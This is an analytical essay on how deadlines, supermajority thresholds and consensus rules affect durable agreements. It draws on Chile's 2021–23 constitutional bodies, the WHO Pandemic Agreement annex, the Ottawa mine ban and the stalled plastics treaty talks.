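Iraq's hurried constitution has been in force for 21 years, longer than the typical nineteen. Of the constitutions drafted more patiently, India's has been in force since 1950, Tunisia's lasted eight years until President Kais Saied replaced it in 2022, and Nepal's is too young to count for much. However, the formal survival of Iraq's constitution overstates its success. Jonathan Morrow, a lawyer who worked with Iraqi negotiators in Baghdad in July and August 2005, argues in *Deconstituting Mesopotamia* that the drafting process probably strengthened the Sunni insurgency and hastened the slide into civil war. Morrow's employer was running a programme to make the process more inclusive, so his judgment is not neutral, but the sequence of events fits it.

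The best comparative evidence on durability comes from peace talks. *Time to Agree* (Pinfari 2011) compared 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts and found that broad agreements could occur under time pressure, but durable ones occurred only when the pressure was low or absent. According to the doctoral thesis of the same title behind the article (Pinfari 2010), the comparison covers 1990 to 2005 and counts both practical deadlines, such as elections and expiring ceasefires, and artificial ones, such as a summit hosted by a third country or a date set by a mediator. An agreement gets the top score for durability if it ended the fighting and held for five years, and zero if it failed within one.

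The method, fuzzy-set analysis, scores every case between 0 and 1 on each condition and looks for combinations of conditions that are reliably associated with an outcome. Time pressure was associated with broad agreements when both sides were stuck in a costly stalemate. Low time pressure was associated with durable agreements when the conflict was also relatively mild. Among the 43 episodes with such a stalemate, the combinations most reliably associated with durable agreements were little or no time pressure together with either many issues or complicated decision-making on one or both sides.

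There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The strongest combination for durability in the main analysis, a costly stalemate plus complicated decision-making, does not include time pressure, and Pinfari describes time as a secondary factor. Mediators may also be more likely to set deadlines in the conflicts that are going worst, which would make deadlines look harmful for the same reason that strict thresholds did in the earlier example of the 200 countries. Finally, 20 of the 43 stalemate episodes combined an intense conflict with strong outside intervention, and among these, artificial deadlines did appear alongside durable agreements. This subset is small, but it contains the kind of case in which mediators are most tempted to set a deadline.

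The case studies suggest that extra time helps divided groups agree among themselves before they negotiate with the other side. In Bougainville, an island fighting to secede from Papua New Guinea, New Zealand's diplomats organised talks in 1997 with no time limit, which let the rebel factions meet and reach agreement before they faced the government. An earlier meeting of the factions, sponsored by Australia, had failed. The truce that followed the 1997 talks opened the way to a settlement. Iraq's Sunni Arabs, who had no single leadership and had sat out the election, also needed time to agree among themselves but got very little.

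Pinfari also explains why a hard deadline worked at Dayton in 1995, where Bosnia's warring parties reached a settlement under extreme pressure in the last days. By then they had settled Bosnia's main constitutional features and the status of Sarajevo, and the one big question left was exactly where to draw the line between the country's two halves. At Camp David in 2000, Israeli and Palestinian leaders had no clear agenda and had not narrowed their differences when the pressure came, and the summit failed. The two conflicts differed in many other ways, as Pinfari acknowledges, but a deadline seems much better at resolving one last disagreement than many at once.

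### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Drafters can meet a deadline by postponing the issue that is hardest to settle. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) planned to finish a pandemic treaty by their annual assembly in 2024. They missed that deadline, extended it by a year, and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. To do so, they left the most contested part, a system for sharing dangerous pathogens, to an annex that a new working group would write.

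Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and in return they would get rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. States cannot sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted the annex, so the text they adopted eighteen months ago still binds nobody.

The 2025 deadline clearly sped up agreement. Without it, governments would probably have gone on arguing about the whole treaty and not only about the annex. The result is less good for durability. Moving one question to the annex left negotiators with a single gap to close, which helped at Dayton, but it also removed most of the other issues on which a government might have traded a concession. Governments also lose little if the annex negotiations fail, because countries would keep their existing arrangements.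 That suits a government that would otherwise have to guarantee a share of its vaccines to others.

Delegates at a conference on AI could easily do the same. They could meet their deadline by adopting general principles and leaving inspection or enforcement to an annex, which the leading AI states would have little reason to finish quickly.

The working group has already missed one deadline, the May 2026 assembly. In July, WHO (2026) reported that members agreed they needed more discussion. A week of talks in September ended without consensus on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, the role of laboratories and databases, or the system's advisory group, though delegates thought their positions were converging. Some delegates told Ramakrishnan (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026) that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. That same month,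 one of the architects of the original agreement gave the opposite advice in *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026).

In November the French global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. After two weeks of negotiation that month, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The annex is still unfinished. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments recommit to having it ready for the May 2027 assembly, though they can set another date if they miss that one too.

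## Voting thresholds in constitutional assemblies

People usually defend high voting thresholds as protection for minorities, because such thresholds force a majority to win over some of its opponents. They also slow agreement and give holdouts more bargaining power. Chile's drafting bodies used a two-thirds rule in 2021 and 2022 and a three-fifths rule in 2023. Both times, the minority had too few seats to block proposals, and voters rejected the text.

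### The cost of requiring more votes

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine someone choosing a group's voting rule when nobody can predict who will be on the winning side. That person expects some harm from decisions that go against them, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. These fall as more members have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because nobody will consent to their own loss. But the more members have to agree, the more time and effort the person expects to spend on reaching agreement. If N is the number of votes needed, C(N) the external cost and D(N) the cost of reaching agreement, the best rule is the N that minimizes C(N) + D(N).

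This example uses invented figures for a group of 100. The last column is for a member who expects to lose twice as much as the others when outvoted.

| Votes needed | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total for the more exposed member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 67 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 77 |
| 75 | 22 | 26 | 48 | 70 |
| 90 | 8 | 60 | 68 | 76 |
| 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

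An ordinary member does best with a threshold of 67 and the exposed member with 75. Unanimity is the worst rule for both.

Agreement becomes much harder to reach near unanimity because members can no longer be replaced. If a majority is enough and one member asks for too much, the others can recruit someone else. Under unanimity, every member's consent is essential, so each can demand most of the gains in exchange for it. In their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a change to the zoning rules for a property fails if 20 per cent of the neighbouring owners object. Getting 80 per cent of the neighbours to agree is much easier than getting all of them, since the applicant doesn't need any particular one.

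Real assemblies often differ from this account in two ways. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different rules for different decisions, with something close to unanimity where a decision could severely harm a person, such as by taking their property, but drafting bodies often apply one threshold to every clause. Drafters also usually have a good idea which side they will be on, so they argue about the threshold as rivals, with large parties wanting a low one and small parties a high one.

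### Counting a blocking minority

In a body of n members where a text needs at least a share q of the votes, the blocking minority is

n − ⌈qn⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. The rounded figure is the number of votes needed to pass a clause. Subtracting it from n gives the number of members the majority can do without, and one more than that is enough to block.

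In a 155-member assembly with a two-thirds rule, a clause needs 104 votes, so 52 members can block it. In a 51-member assembly with a three-fifths rule, a clause needs 31 votes, so 21 members can block it.

The formula needs adjusting for rules that say "more than", because more than half of 100 is 51 votes, while rounding up half of 100 gives 50. The threshold also depends on whether n is the whole membership or only those who vote. Chile's convention counted the whole membership, so abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting no. In the earlier example of a treaty conference, only the 120 states that voted counted, so a leading AI state that dislikes the text can block it only if at least 40 others also vote no.

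### Chile's convention, 2021 to 2022

After a small rise in Santiago's metro fares set off mass protests across Chile in October 2019, most parties in Congress signed an agreement on 15 November to replace the constitution that General Pinochet's regime had written in 1980. The agreement and the amendment that followed created a convention of 155 members. Every clause needed the votes of two-thirds of the members, and the finished text needed approval in a referendum with compulsory voting. In October 2020, 78 per cent of voters chose to have a new constitution.

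Chile's right-wing parties had asked for the two-thirds rule. *Elite non-cooperation in polarized democracies* (García-Huidobro, 2023) describes it as political insurance, because the right gave up the 1980 constitution in exchange for a veto over its successor. In return, the left got a "blank page", meaning that if no clause on a subject reached two-thirds, the 1980 clause would not carry over. The centre and left thought the threshold excessive, because amending the 1980 constitution already took two-thirds and the right had used that rule for years to stop reforms (Ginsburg and Álvarez, 2023, *It's the procedures, stupid*). So both sides expected the right to hold more than a third of the seats.

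In the 2021 election for Chile's Constitutional Convention, the right-wing coalition Vamos por Chile won 37 of the 155 seats, 15 short of the 52 it needed to block clauses under the two-thirds rule. A three-quarters rule would have raised the votes needed to pass a clause to 117 and lowered the blocking minority to 39, which would still have left the coalition two seats short.

After the agreement, Congress had changed the election rules to let independents run on their own lists, require equal numbers of men and women, and reserve 17 seats for Indigenous peoples. Larrain, Negretto and Voigt (2023), in *How not to write a constitution*, count 104 independents among the 155 members, including those elected on party lists or to reserved seats. García-Huidobro argues that the right saw these changes as cancelling its insurance.

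The timing of the election probably hurt the right more than the seat formula did. Its list won 24 per cent of the seats with 20.6 per cent of the vote, so the formula slightly favoured it. But the election was held in May 2021, when the right-wing president, Sebastián Piñera, was deeply unpopular. Voting was voluntary, and only 41.5 per cent of the electorate took part. Six months later the right won 68 of the 155 seats in the Chamber of Deputies. The convention was the same size, and 68 seats there would have been far more than the right needed to block clauses.

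Electing independents may also have produced members whose views differed from those of their voters. A post on the law blog I-CONnect gives the hypothetical example of a farmer who votes for a candidate because of a promise to fight climate change, then finds that the candidate wants to replace the farmer's water rights with government permits. A party label would have given the farmer some idea of the candidate's other views.

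### Who could block, and what it did to the drafting

The two-thirds rule gave some members a veto. Rozas, Henríquez and Mascareño (2026), in *Roll-call data and ideological estimates from two consecutive constitutional bodies*, classify the convention's members as 76 on the left, 27 on the centre-left, 15 in the centre and 37 on the right. The left and centre-left together had 103 votes, one short of the 104 they needed, while the right and centre together had 52, exactly enough to block. Members did not always vote with their sector, but these totals are consistent with *Chile's failed constitutional intent* (Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo, 2023), a study of the committee on the political system, which found that moderates sometimes joined the right to stop the more radical proposals. The threshold therefore gave power to the centre, and the right had influence only when the centre sided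 with it.

The convention's committees could approve a proposal by simple majority, but the plenary needed two-thirds. Ginsburg and Álvarez point out that members joined the committees that interested them, so a committee's typical member could be far from the member whose vote was decisive in the plenary. Suppose the members are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and a committee attracts people between 0 and 60. The committee can pass a text that suits someone at 30, but to get two-thirds of the plenary from the left, the same text has to satisfy someone at about 67.

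The first report from the committee on the political system contained 95 articles, and the plenary rejected 93 of them. Palanza and Sotomayor Valarezo defend the tactic behind these rejections, in which moderates let proposals through the committee and then withdrew their support on the floor. This removed the extreme options and let the convention finish on time, but it looked like chaos to the public.

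The convention approved its text clause by clause and never voted on the whole, partly because members feared that a final vote would give opponents another chance to block it. Ginsburg and Álvarez think a final vote could have changed the outcome, since members would have had to defend the package as a whole. It might have strengthened the moderates, who could have asked for changes in return for their votes. The right's 37 members would still have been too few to veto the text.

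The draft had 388 provisions. On 4 September 2022, 61.89 per cent of voters rejected it.

### Chile's council, 2023

The parties then tried to correct what they thought had gone wrong. Under their December 2022 agreement, the new text had to respect twelve principles, and Congress chose a commission of 24 experts to write a first draft for an elected council to revise. Candidates ran on party or coalition lists for the council's 50 ordinary seats, and there was an extra seat for an Indigenous member. Each clause needed the votes of three-fifths of the members.

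This time voters turned against the left. According to Couso's *Tides of Change* (2023), the election became a verdict on President Gabriel Boric's left-wing government at a time of high crime, inflation and an immigration crisis. The far-right Republican Party, founded in 2019, won 23 seats and the traditional right won 11. The left won 16 and, with the Indigenous member, had 17, four short of a blocking minority.

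The Republicans had opposed having a new constitution at all, but they had more than enough seats to block proposals by themselves. With the traditional right they had 34 votes, and they needed only 31 to pass anything. Couso noted that a failed referendum would not hurt the Republicans much, because it would leave in place the existing constitution, which they liked. They could therefore write the text they wanted at little risk.

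| | Convention, 2021–22 | Council, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Members elected | 155 | 51 |
| Threshold | two-thirds | three-fifths |
| Votes needed to pass a clause | 104 | 31 |
| Blocking minority | 52 | 21 |
| Outnumbered side | right, 37 | left with Indigenous member, 17 |
| Seats short of a veto | 15 | 4 |
| Share of members voting yes, average over all floor votes | 53.5% | 77.1% |
| Voters rejecting the text | 61.89% | 55.76% |

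The choice of threshold came close to making a difference in 2023. One elected councillor never took office, which left 50 members. *Two Drafts, Three Referendums, and Four Lessons for Constitution-making from Chile* (Soto 2023) lists 22 of them as Republicans, so the missing councillor must have been a Republican. Under the three-fifths rule it still took 21 members to block a proposal, whereas a two-thirds rule would have required only 17, exactly the number that the left and the Indigenous member had together.

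The election rules mattered at least as much. The Republicans won 35 per cent of the vote and 45 per cent of the seats, while a separate centre-left list won 8.95 per cent of the vote and no seats. A proportional share of the 50 ordinary seats would have given that list about four, the number by which the left fell short, although a fully proportional count would also have changed the other lists' totals.

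A supermajority threshold protects a minority only if it wins enough seats to block a proposal. Whoever chooses the voting system, districts, turnout rule and election date therefore helps decide who gets a veto. In Chile, the right used its bargaining power in 2019 to secure a two-thirds rule, but lost the benefit because the election rules changed and it did badly in the election.

### Other explanations for the two defeats

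Most constitutional drafts put to a referendum pass, so Chile's two defeats in sixteen months need explaining. The lack of a minority veto is one possible cause, but observers have offered several others.

One explanation for the rejection of Chile's first draft is its content. The draft included a right to abortion, a "plurinational" state with somewhat separate legal systems for Indigenous peoples, and possibly weaker protection of property against expropriation. *Chile's Failed Constitution* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that the proposal was radical and out of step with most Chileans. Polls are consistent with this, as average support fell from 56 per cent in January 2022, before voters knew what the committees had approved, to 35 per cent by May. But the content depended on who the convention's members were. A convention with 52 right-wing members would probably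 not have passed several of these clauses, so this explanation is hard to separate from the one about representation.

In *Chile's Constitutional Chaos* (2023), Piscopo and Siavelis dispute that Chile narrowly escaped left-wing authoritarianism when voters rejected the 2022 draft. They attribute the defeat partly to wider illiberal forces and to everyday politics intruding on the process. Their argument explains the 2022 result better than that of December 2023, when voters also rejected a text shaped by the far right.

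Unpopular governments explain much about who was elected to each of Chile's two drafting bodies, as Piñera's low ratings hurt the right in 2021 and Boric's hurt the left in 2023. They do not explain why voters rejected the second draft in December 2023. The right campaigned for that draft and the left against it, so voters who wanted to punish Boric's government should have approved it.

Compulsory voting is also a good explanation of the first defeat but not the second. About 42 per cent of the electorate voted in the convention election and about 86 per cent voted on the convention's text, so most of those who judged the draft had not helped to choose the people who wrote it. In 2023 turnout was 83 per cent for the council election and 85 per cent for the referendum, and the draft still lost.

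García-Huidobro cites polling in which the convention's chaotic behaviour was the main reason for rejecting its text. One member had lied about having cancer, and another admitted voting from the shower. The council was far more orderly, with almost full attendance, but voters rejected its text too. The convention's reputation for chaos also came partly from its voting rules. Committees could approve proposals with a smaller majority than the plenary required, so the plenary publicly rejected one after another.

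Soto also points to constitutional fatigue and a habit of voting no. Chileans had voted against the old constitution, then against the left's draft, then for the party most hostile to the process, and finally against the right's draft. Fatigue and habit could explain the second defeat even if minorities and voting thresholds played no part.

In both referendums, though, a large political bloc had been unable to influence the text and campaigned against it. García-Huidobro reports that before the 2022 vote, the right and centre-left agreed to lower the majority needed to amend the 1980 constitution, so that people who wanted change could vote no without giving up on it. On the night of the council election, President Boric said that the first attempt had failed partly because its supporters had not listened to people who disagreed, and he urged the Republicans not to repeat the mistake (El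 País, *Chile's far-right becomes main political force following Constitutional Council elections*).

The best test would have been a referendum on a text that both sides had accepted, and Chile had such a text. The expert commission, with half its members nominated by left-wing parties and half by right-wing parties, agreed on a draft that everyone from the Communists to the Republicans supported. The council discarded it. Soto, as the commission's vice-president, had reason to think well of its work, but the agreement is a matter of record. Voters might have rejected that draft too. Couso (2024) warns against expecting polarisation to stop because a country has started writing a constitution.

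### Agreement between rival parties in 128 constitutions

*Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer 2021) provides the best cross-national evidence. It compares 128 constitutions from 1900 to 2015 that countries adopted under democracy or kept in force mostly under democracy. Negretto also co-wrote the study of Chile with Larrain and Voigt, so the two works are not entirely independent.

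A constitution counts as having "plural approval" if at least two independent parties or groups had seats in the drafting body and at least two of them had to cooperate to meet its decision rule. This depends on the balance of seats as well as the voting threshold. Thailand's 1997 constitution qualifies, although it needed only an absolute majority to pass, because no party had a majority alone. South Africa's 1996 constitution, which needed a two-thirds majority, also qualifies. Of the 128 constitutions studied, 71 had plural approval.

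The outcome is a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1, which rates civil liberties, the rule of law, independent courts and limits on the executive. The researchers compared its average in the ten years before drafting began with its average in the ten years after the constitution took effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other, so fixed differences between countries drop out. The *Online Appendix to "Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy"* gives these averages:

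| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural approval | 0.234 | 0.503 | +0.269 |
| No plural approval | 0.208 | 0.319 | +0.111 |
| Difference | 0.026 | 0.184 | 0.158 |

Both groups improved, as expected when many of these countries had just become democracies. The group with plural approval improved by 0.158 more, about two-thirds of the index's standard deviation.

In a 2018 draft by Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer, the estimate for plural approval falls from 0.17 to 0.112 after adjusting for the decade and the age of the democracy, to 0.097 after adding population, and to 0.077 after adding income per head. The last figure is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Income matters because richer countries were more likely to have plural approval. The appendix to the published article gives 0.065 with a different set of controls, including the strength of civil society and party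 competition. That figure may be too low, since a constitution with plural approval could itself strengthen both. A fair reading is that plural approval helps by between a quarter and two-thirds of a standard deviation.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without plural approval. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer checked this with a placebo test, which looks for an effect in the years before drafting began, but nobody can verify the assumption directly. Evenly matched parties that are already willing to compromise would probably write a constitution together and govern better afterwards, whatever rule they used.

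The appendix also reports plural approval in 28 of the 37 bodies that required a qualified majority, meaning some share well above half (76 per cent), and in 41 of the 77 that required an absolute majority of members (53 per cent). Plural approval was also more common in bodies elected by proportional representation (40 of 62, or 65 per cent) than in those elected by majoritarian systems (13 of 28, or 46 per cent). These raw counts are not adjusted for other factors, but they suggest that the electoral system matters nearly as much as the threshold. Nine of the 37 qualified-majority bodies had a dominant group that could pass the constitution alone, as the right could in Chile's council.

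Constitutions that needed the support of three or more political forces did no better than those that needed two. If that holds generally, a threshold only needs to be high enough that the largest group must find a partner, and raising it further would make agreement harder to reach without improving the result.

The benefit also fades. In the 2018 draft, the extra improvement in democracy is statistically significant for the first six years after enactment, or the first four after controlling for income, and is indistinguishable from zero after about seven. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer expected this because a government keeps to the bargain while the other parties are strong enough to resist a breach, and elections eventually change who is strong. They measured how democratic a country was, not how long its constitution lasted.

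## Consensus and majority voting at treaty conferences

A state that loses a vote at a treaty conference can decline to ratify, so diplomats often avoid voting and adopt treaties by consensus. This keeps reluctant governments in the negotiations, but it also lets any one of them block the text.

### How consensus works

During negotiations, delegates put square brackets around any words that a participant does not accept. A draft might say that parties "[shall] [should] limit production" if some states want "shall" and others want "should". Much of the negotiation consists of removing brackets by deleting the words, finding a vaguer phrase or conceding one disputed point in exchange for another. Near the end, the chair usually writes a version without brackets and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the chair brings down the gavel and the conference has adopted the text.

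A conference can adopt a text by consensus even if some states dislike it and never say yes. Bryce reports in *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* that Christiana Figueres, one of the architects of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, complains that people now confuse consensus with unanimity. Governments that dislike a text often stay silent, because a lone objector is blamed in public. In practice, the governments that can block a text are those that do not mind the blame or have others objecting with them. At the COP30 climate conference in Brazil in 2025, Saudi Arabia and a handful of others opposed a phrase about moving away from fossil fuels, and the conference dropped it, although an earlier conference had agreed to it.

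Late concessions under consensus tend to come from the states that want a treaty most. On the last night, such a state will usually give up a disputed paragraph to avoid ending the conference without a treaty, while a state that is content with no treaty can wait. In Buchanan and Tullock's account of unanimity, a holdout demands a share of the gains in return for its vote. At a treaty conference, the holdout often wants only the removal of a clause that would constrain it, not a payment.

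### Keeping a vote in reserve

Many conferences aim for consensus but allow a vote if it fails. Under UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024), written for the plastics treaty talks, members must make every effort to reach consensus. If those efforts fail, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide "as a last resort". Existing organisations may have their own voting rules. The WHO's constitution, for example, lets its assembly adopt conventions by a two-thirds majority (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, *Voting rights in treaties*, 2024).

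The possibility of a vote can change how states negotiate even if nobody calls one. Suppose 110 of the 150 states present want a strict clause. If the rules allow a two-thirds vote, the other 40 know they would lose, so they are better off offering their support early in return for softer wording. Under pure consensus they can block the clause, so they have no reason to offer anything. David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Bryce that knowing a vote is possible is enough to make states negotiate in good faith.

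Governments that expect to lose votes fight over the rules of procedure before anyone discusses the treaty. In the climate negotiations, oil-producing states got the voting rule put into brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed, in 1991. The rule is still in brackets 35 years later, and the parties decide by consensus.

### How the Mine Ban Convention got around consensus

Talks on anti-personnel mines began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a consensus forum that also hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. Its parties finished revising their rules on mines on 3 May 1996. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) recounts that the revision fell far short of a total ban, although more than 40 states already supported one. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was no more promising, because it also worked by consensus. In 1997 the Arms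 Control Association judged that the conference was unlikely to finish a landmine agreement any time soon.

In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for states sympathetic to a ban on anti-personnel mines. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the governments there by inviting every government to come to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the first draft within weeks and revised it twice before formal negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997.

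The Oslo conference had a two-thirds rule for use if consensus failed, but its rule on who could vote probably mattered more. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly had passed a resolution urging states to negotiate a ban, by 157 votes to none with 10 abstentions. The resolution was non-binding, so supporting it committed states to little. Six months later 156 states came to a preparatory conference in Brussels, but only 97 signed a declaration committing them to a comprehensive ban. Norway gave votes at Oslo only to states that had formally supported the declaration and admitted the rest as observers.

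If all 156 states had voted in Oslo, a text would have needed 104 votes, and 53 states could have blocked it, fewer than the 59 that did not sign in Brussels. With only the 97 signatories voting, the text needed 65 votes, and 33 states could block it. Many of the 59 were probably undecided rather than hostile, and more states came to support the declaration before Oslo, but the admission rule removed most of the likely opposition.

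The Oslo conference on banning anti-personnel mines did not vote on the substance of the treaty. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that the chairman, South Africa's Jacob Selebi, moved the text forward by judging where most delegations stood. The United States had joined late and wanted to keep an anti-tank weapon that contains anti-personnel mines, keep using mines in Korea, and be able to withdraw from the treaty if attacked. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of this. But African states made up about a third of the participants and opposed any exceptions, so the United States could not have won two-thirds of the votes. It withdrew from the talks instead of forcing a vote it would lose, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September.

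Delegates also doubted that concessions would have achieved much. They told Velin that even a much weaker text, rewritten to suit the United States, would not have brought in Russia and China.

Members of the finished treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they cannot make reservations. The verification rules are much less strict. Some governments had wanted detailed inspection, while others thought a clear prohibition was enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted as much verification as possible but urged states not to let the question delay the ban. One senior source complained to Velin that the result was "a loose system" that would keep Russia, China and India away. A coalition of willing states can agree quickly on a strict rule partly because its members do not expect one another to cheat.

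In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which entered into force on 1 March 1999. It had 166 parties on 1 December 2025, just before the first withdrawals took effect. China, Russia and the United States never joined. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines.

The treaty also seems to have influenced some states outside it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It might have done without mines anyway, since its armed forces have other weapons and little need for static defences. Its restraint weakened further in December 2025, when the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new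 policy that allows mines to be used anywhere.

### Rome and the Arms Trade Treaty

The 1998 Rome conference adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court by vote. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States wanted to prevent it from trying citizens of countries that had not joined. When most governments refused, the United States called for a vote on the whole package and lost heavily. China and Israel also voted against the statute. More than 120 states have joined the court, but the United States, China, Russia and India have not, and Burundi and the Philippines were the first members to leave. Powerful states outside a treaty can also act against it, as the United States did when it imposed sanctions on the court's officials.

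The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, went to a vote only at the last step. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, where those three governments had no veto, and the Assembly adopted it within days. Russia and China abstained, though China joined later. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Supporters of the nuclear test ban treaty had also taken their text to the Assembly in 1996, after a body that required consensus failed to adopt it.

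The switch of forum in 2013 had a limited effect because diplomats had already written the text under consensus, with the concessions that the larger arms exporters had asked for. The vote only overrode the last three objectors. A conference that follows this route gets a milder treaty than Oslo's, and only if nearly all states already agree.

| Treaty | How states adopted it | Large powers outside at the end of 2026 |
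|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | New forum with a vote in reserve, which nobody used | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Rome Statute, 1998 | Conference vote on the whole text | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Blocked under consensus, then a General Assembly vote | United States, Russia, India |

### Five states leave

The Mine Ban Convention lost no members in its first 26 years in force (Hermon and Siekierski, 2026). Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). All five governments cited Russia's war against Ukraine. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, and Poland's, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026. The treaty still has more than 160 members, according to *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty* (Hermon and Siekierski,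 2026).

The treaty's withdrawal clause helps to explain the timing, because it gave states a reason to leave before a war started. Under Article 20, a state that is in an armed conflict when its notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected this at their annual meeting, because the treaty has no provision for suspension. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research institute, argues that the five neighbours left while they still lawfully could.

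In Oslo one state proposed letting members use mines "under exceptional circumstances" for their national security. The others refused because they thought this would undermine the whole treaty. With that exception, Finland and Poland might still be members, but they would also be free to lay mines in exactly the situation they fear. Abramson reports that three of the five withdrawing states plan to start producing mines. The treaty would have looked more durable, but its effect on those countries in a war would have been much the same as it is now that they have left.

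Only about 3 per cent of the members have left, but they left because of Russia, a powerful neighbour that never joined. This suggests that the absence of a major power can weaken a treaty decades after its adoption, which is a fair argument for consensus. However, Russia would probably not have signed anything strict enough to reassure Finland, so consensus would not have removed the threat either.

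### The plastics talks

In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly set up a committee to write a treaty on plastic pollution, with a two-year timetable. About 100 countries want the treaty to deal with the growth of plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production and prefer to concentrate on waste.

The dispute over voting began at the committee's second session, in Paris in May 2023, when Saudi Arabia, backed by Iran, India, Brazil and China, challenged the rule that allowed a two-thirds vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 30 May 2023* (2023) records that Micronesia asked whether the committee could settle by vote whether voting was allowed, since the draft rules already applied provisionally and let a simple majority decide procedural matters. The chair promised to work towards consensus instead.

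The argument took two of the five days. It ended with a statement that members had "differing views" on the rule, and that if anyone invoked the rule before the committee formally adopted its rules of procedure, members would "recall this lack of agreement". Bryce says this effectively put the voting rule into brackets. But the draft that UNEP reissued in July 2024 still contains the rule without brackets, so a government could lawfully ask for a vote, though because of the statement, doing so would start a fight about procedure.

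Members have also disagreed over how to count the European Union's votes. The EU wants to cast one vote for each of its member states, currently 27, and the drafts differ on whether those states must be present. These rules can decide a close vote. According to Schouten and colleagues, the EU threatened to walk out of the WHO's pandemic talks over a similar clause.

The fifth session, in Busan in late 2024, failed to agree on a treaty. At the sixth, in Geneva in August 2025, the chair circulated a text the day before the talks were due to end. It was no longer binding and contained no controls on production and nothing on harmful chemicals. Mexico's negotiator called it "an empty shell", and most delegations rejected it. Consensus is better known for letting a minority block a strong text, but here it let the majority block a weak one. The chair failed to find a compromise overnight and resigned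 two months later.

Campaigners blame the procedure, and IPEN's *To Advance the Plastics Treaty, Negotiations Must Move Past Abuse of Consensus* (2026) urges governments to start voting, noting that an earlier session did so. But a vote on production limits might not succeed. Bryce counts 184 countries in the talks. If all of them voted, a two-thirds majority would take 123 votes, 23 more than the 100 or so supporters could provide. With 100 votes, they could win only if no more than 50 states voted against, so at least 34 of the other 84 would have to abstain or stay away. Some might, since a government that dislikes limits may not want to be on record against them. Still, supporters may be reluctant to call a vote as much because they could lose it as out of politeness.

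Other forums offer the same advantages as Oslo. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2026), a campaign group, suggests the General Assembly or a protocol to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which allows voting. Switzerland's negotiator, Felix Wertli, told Bryce that there was not enough support for leaving the UN system. Under a plastics ban among willing countries, companies could also move production to countries outside the treaty and keep exporting, a problem the mine ban mostly did not face. Some experts Bryce quotes think a treaty could still work if it included the largest consumer countries, which could refuse the imports.

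At the end of 2026 there is still no plastics treaty. *India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights* (2026) reports that at an informal meeting in Nairobi in June, India repeated that decisions must be by consensus and opposed any cap on production. In October the new chair, Julio Cordano, thought a deal possible at the next session, in Nairobi in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Cordano has since circulated a paper with optional wording that would leave production out of the treaty. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* quotes an environmental lawyer who called the paper a "U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano replied that everybody has to be able to accept the treaty in the end, and a chair working under consensus has to think this way.

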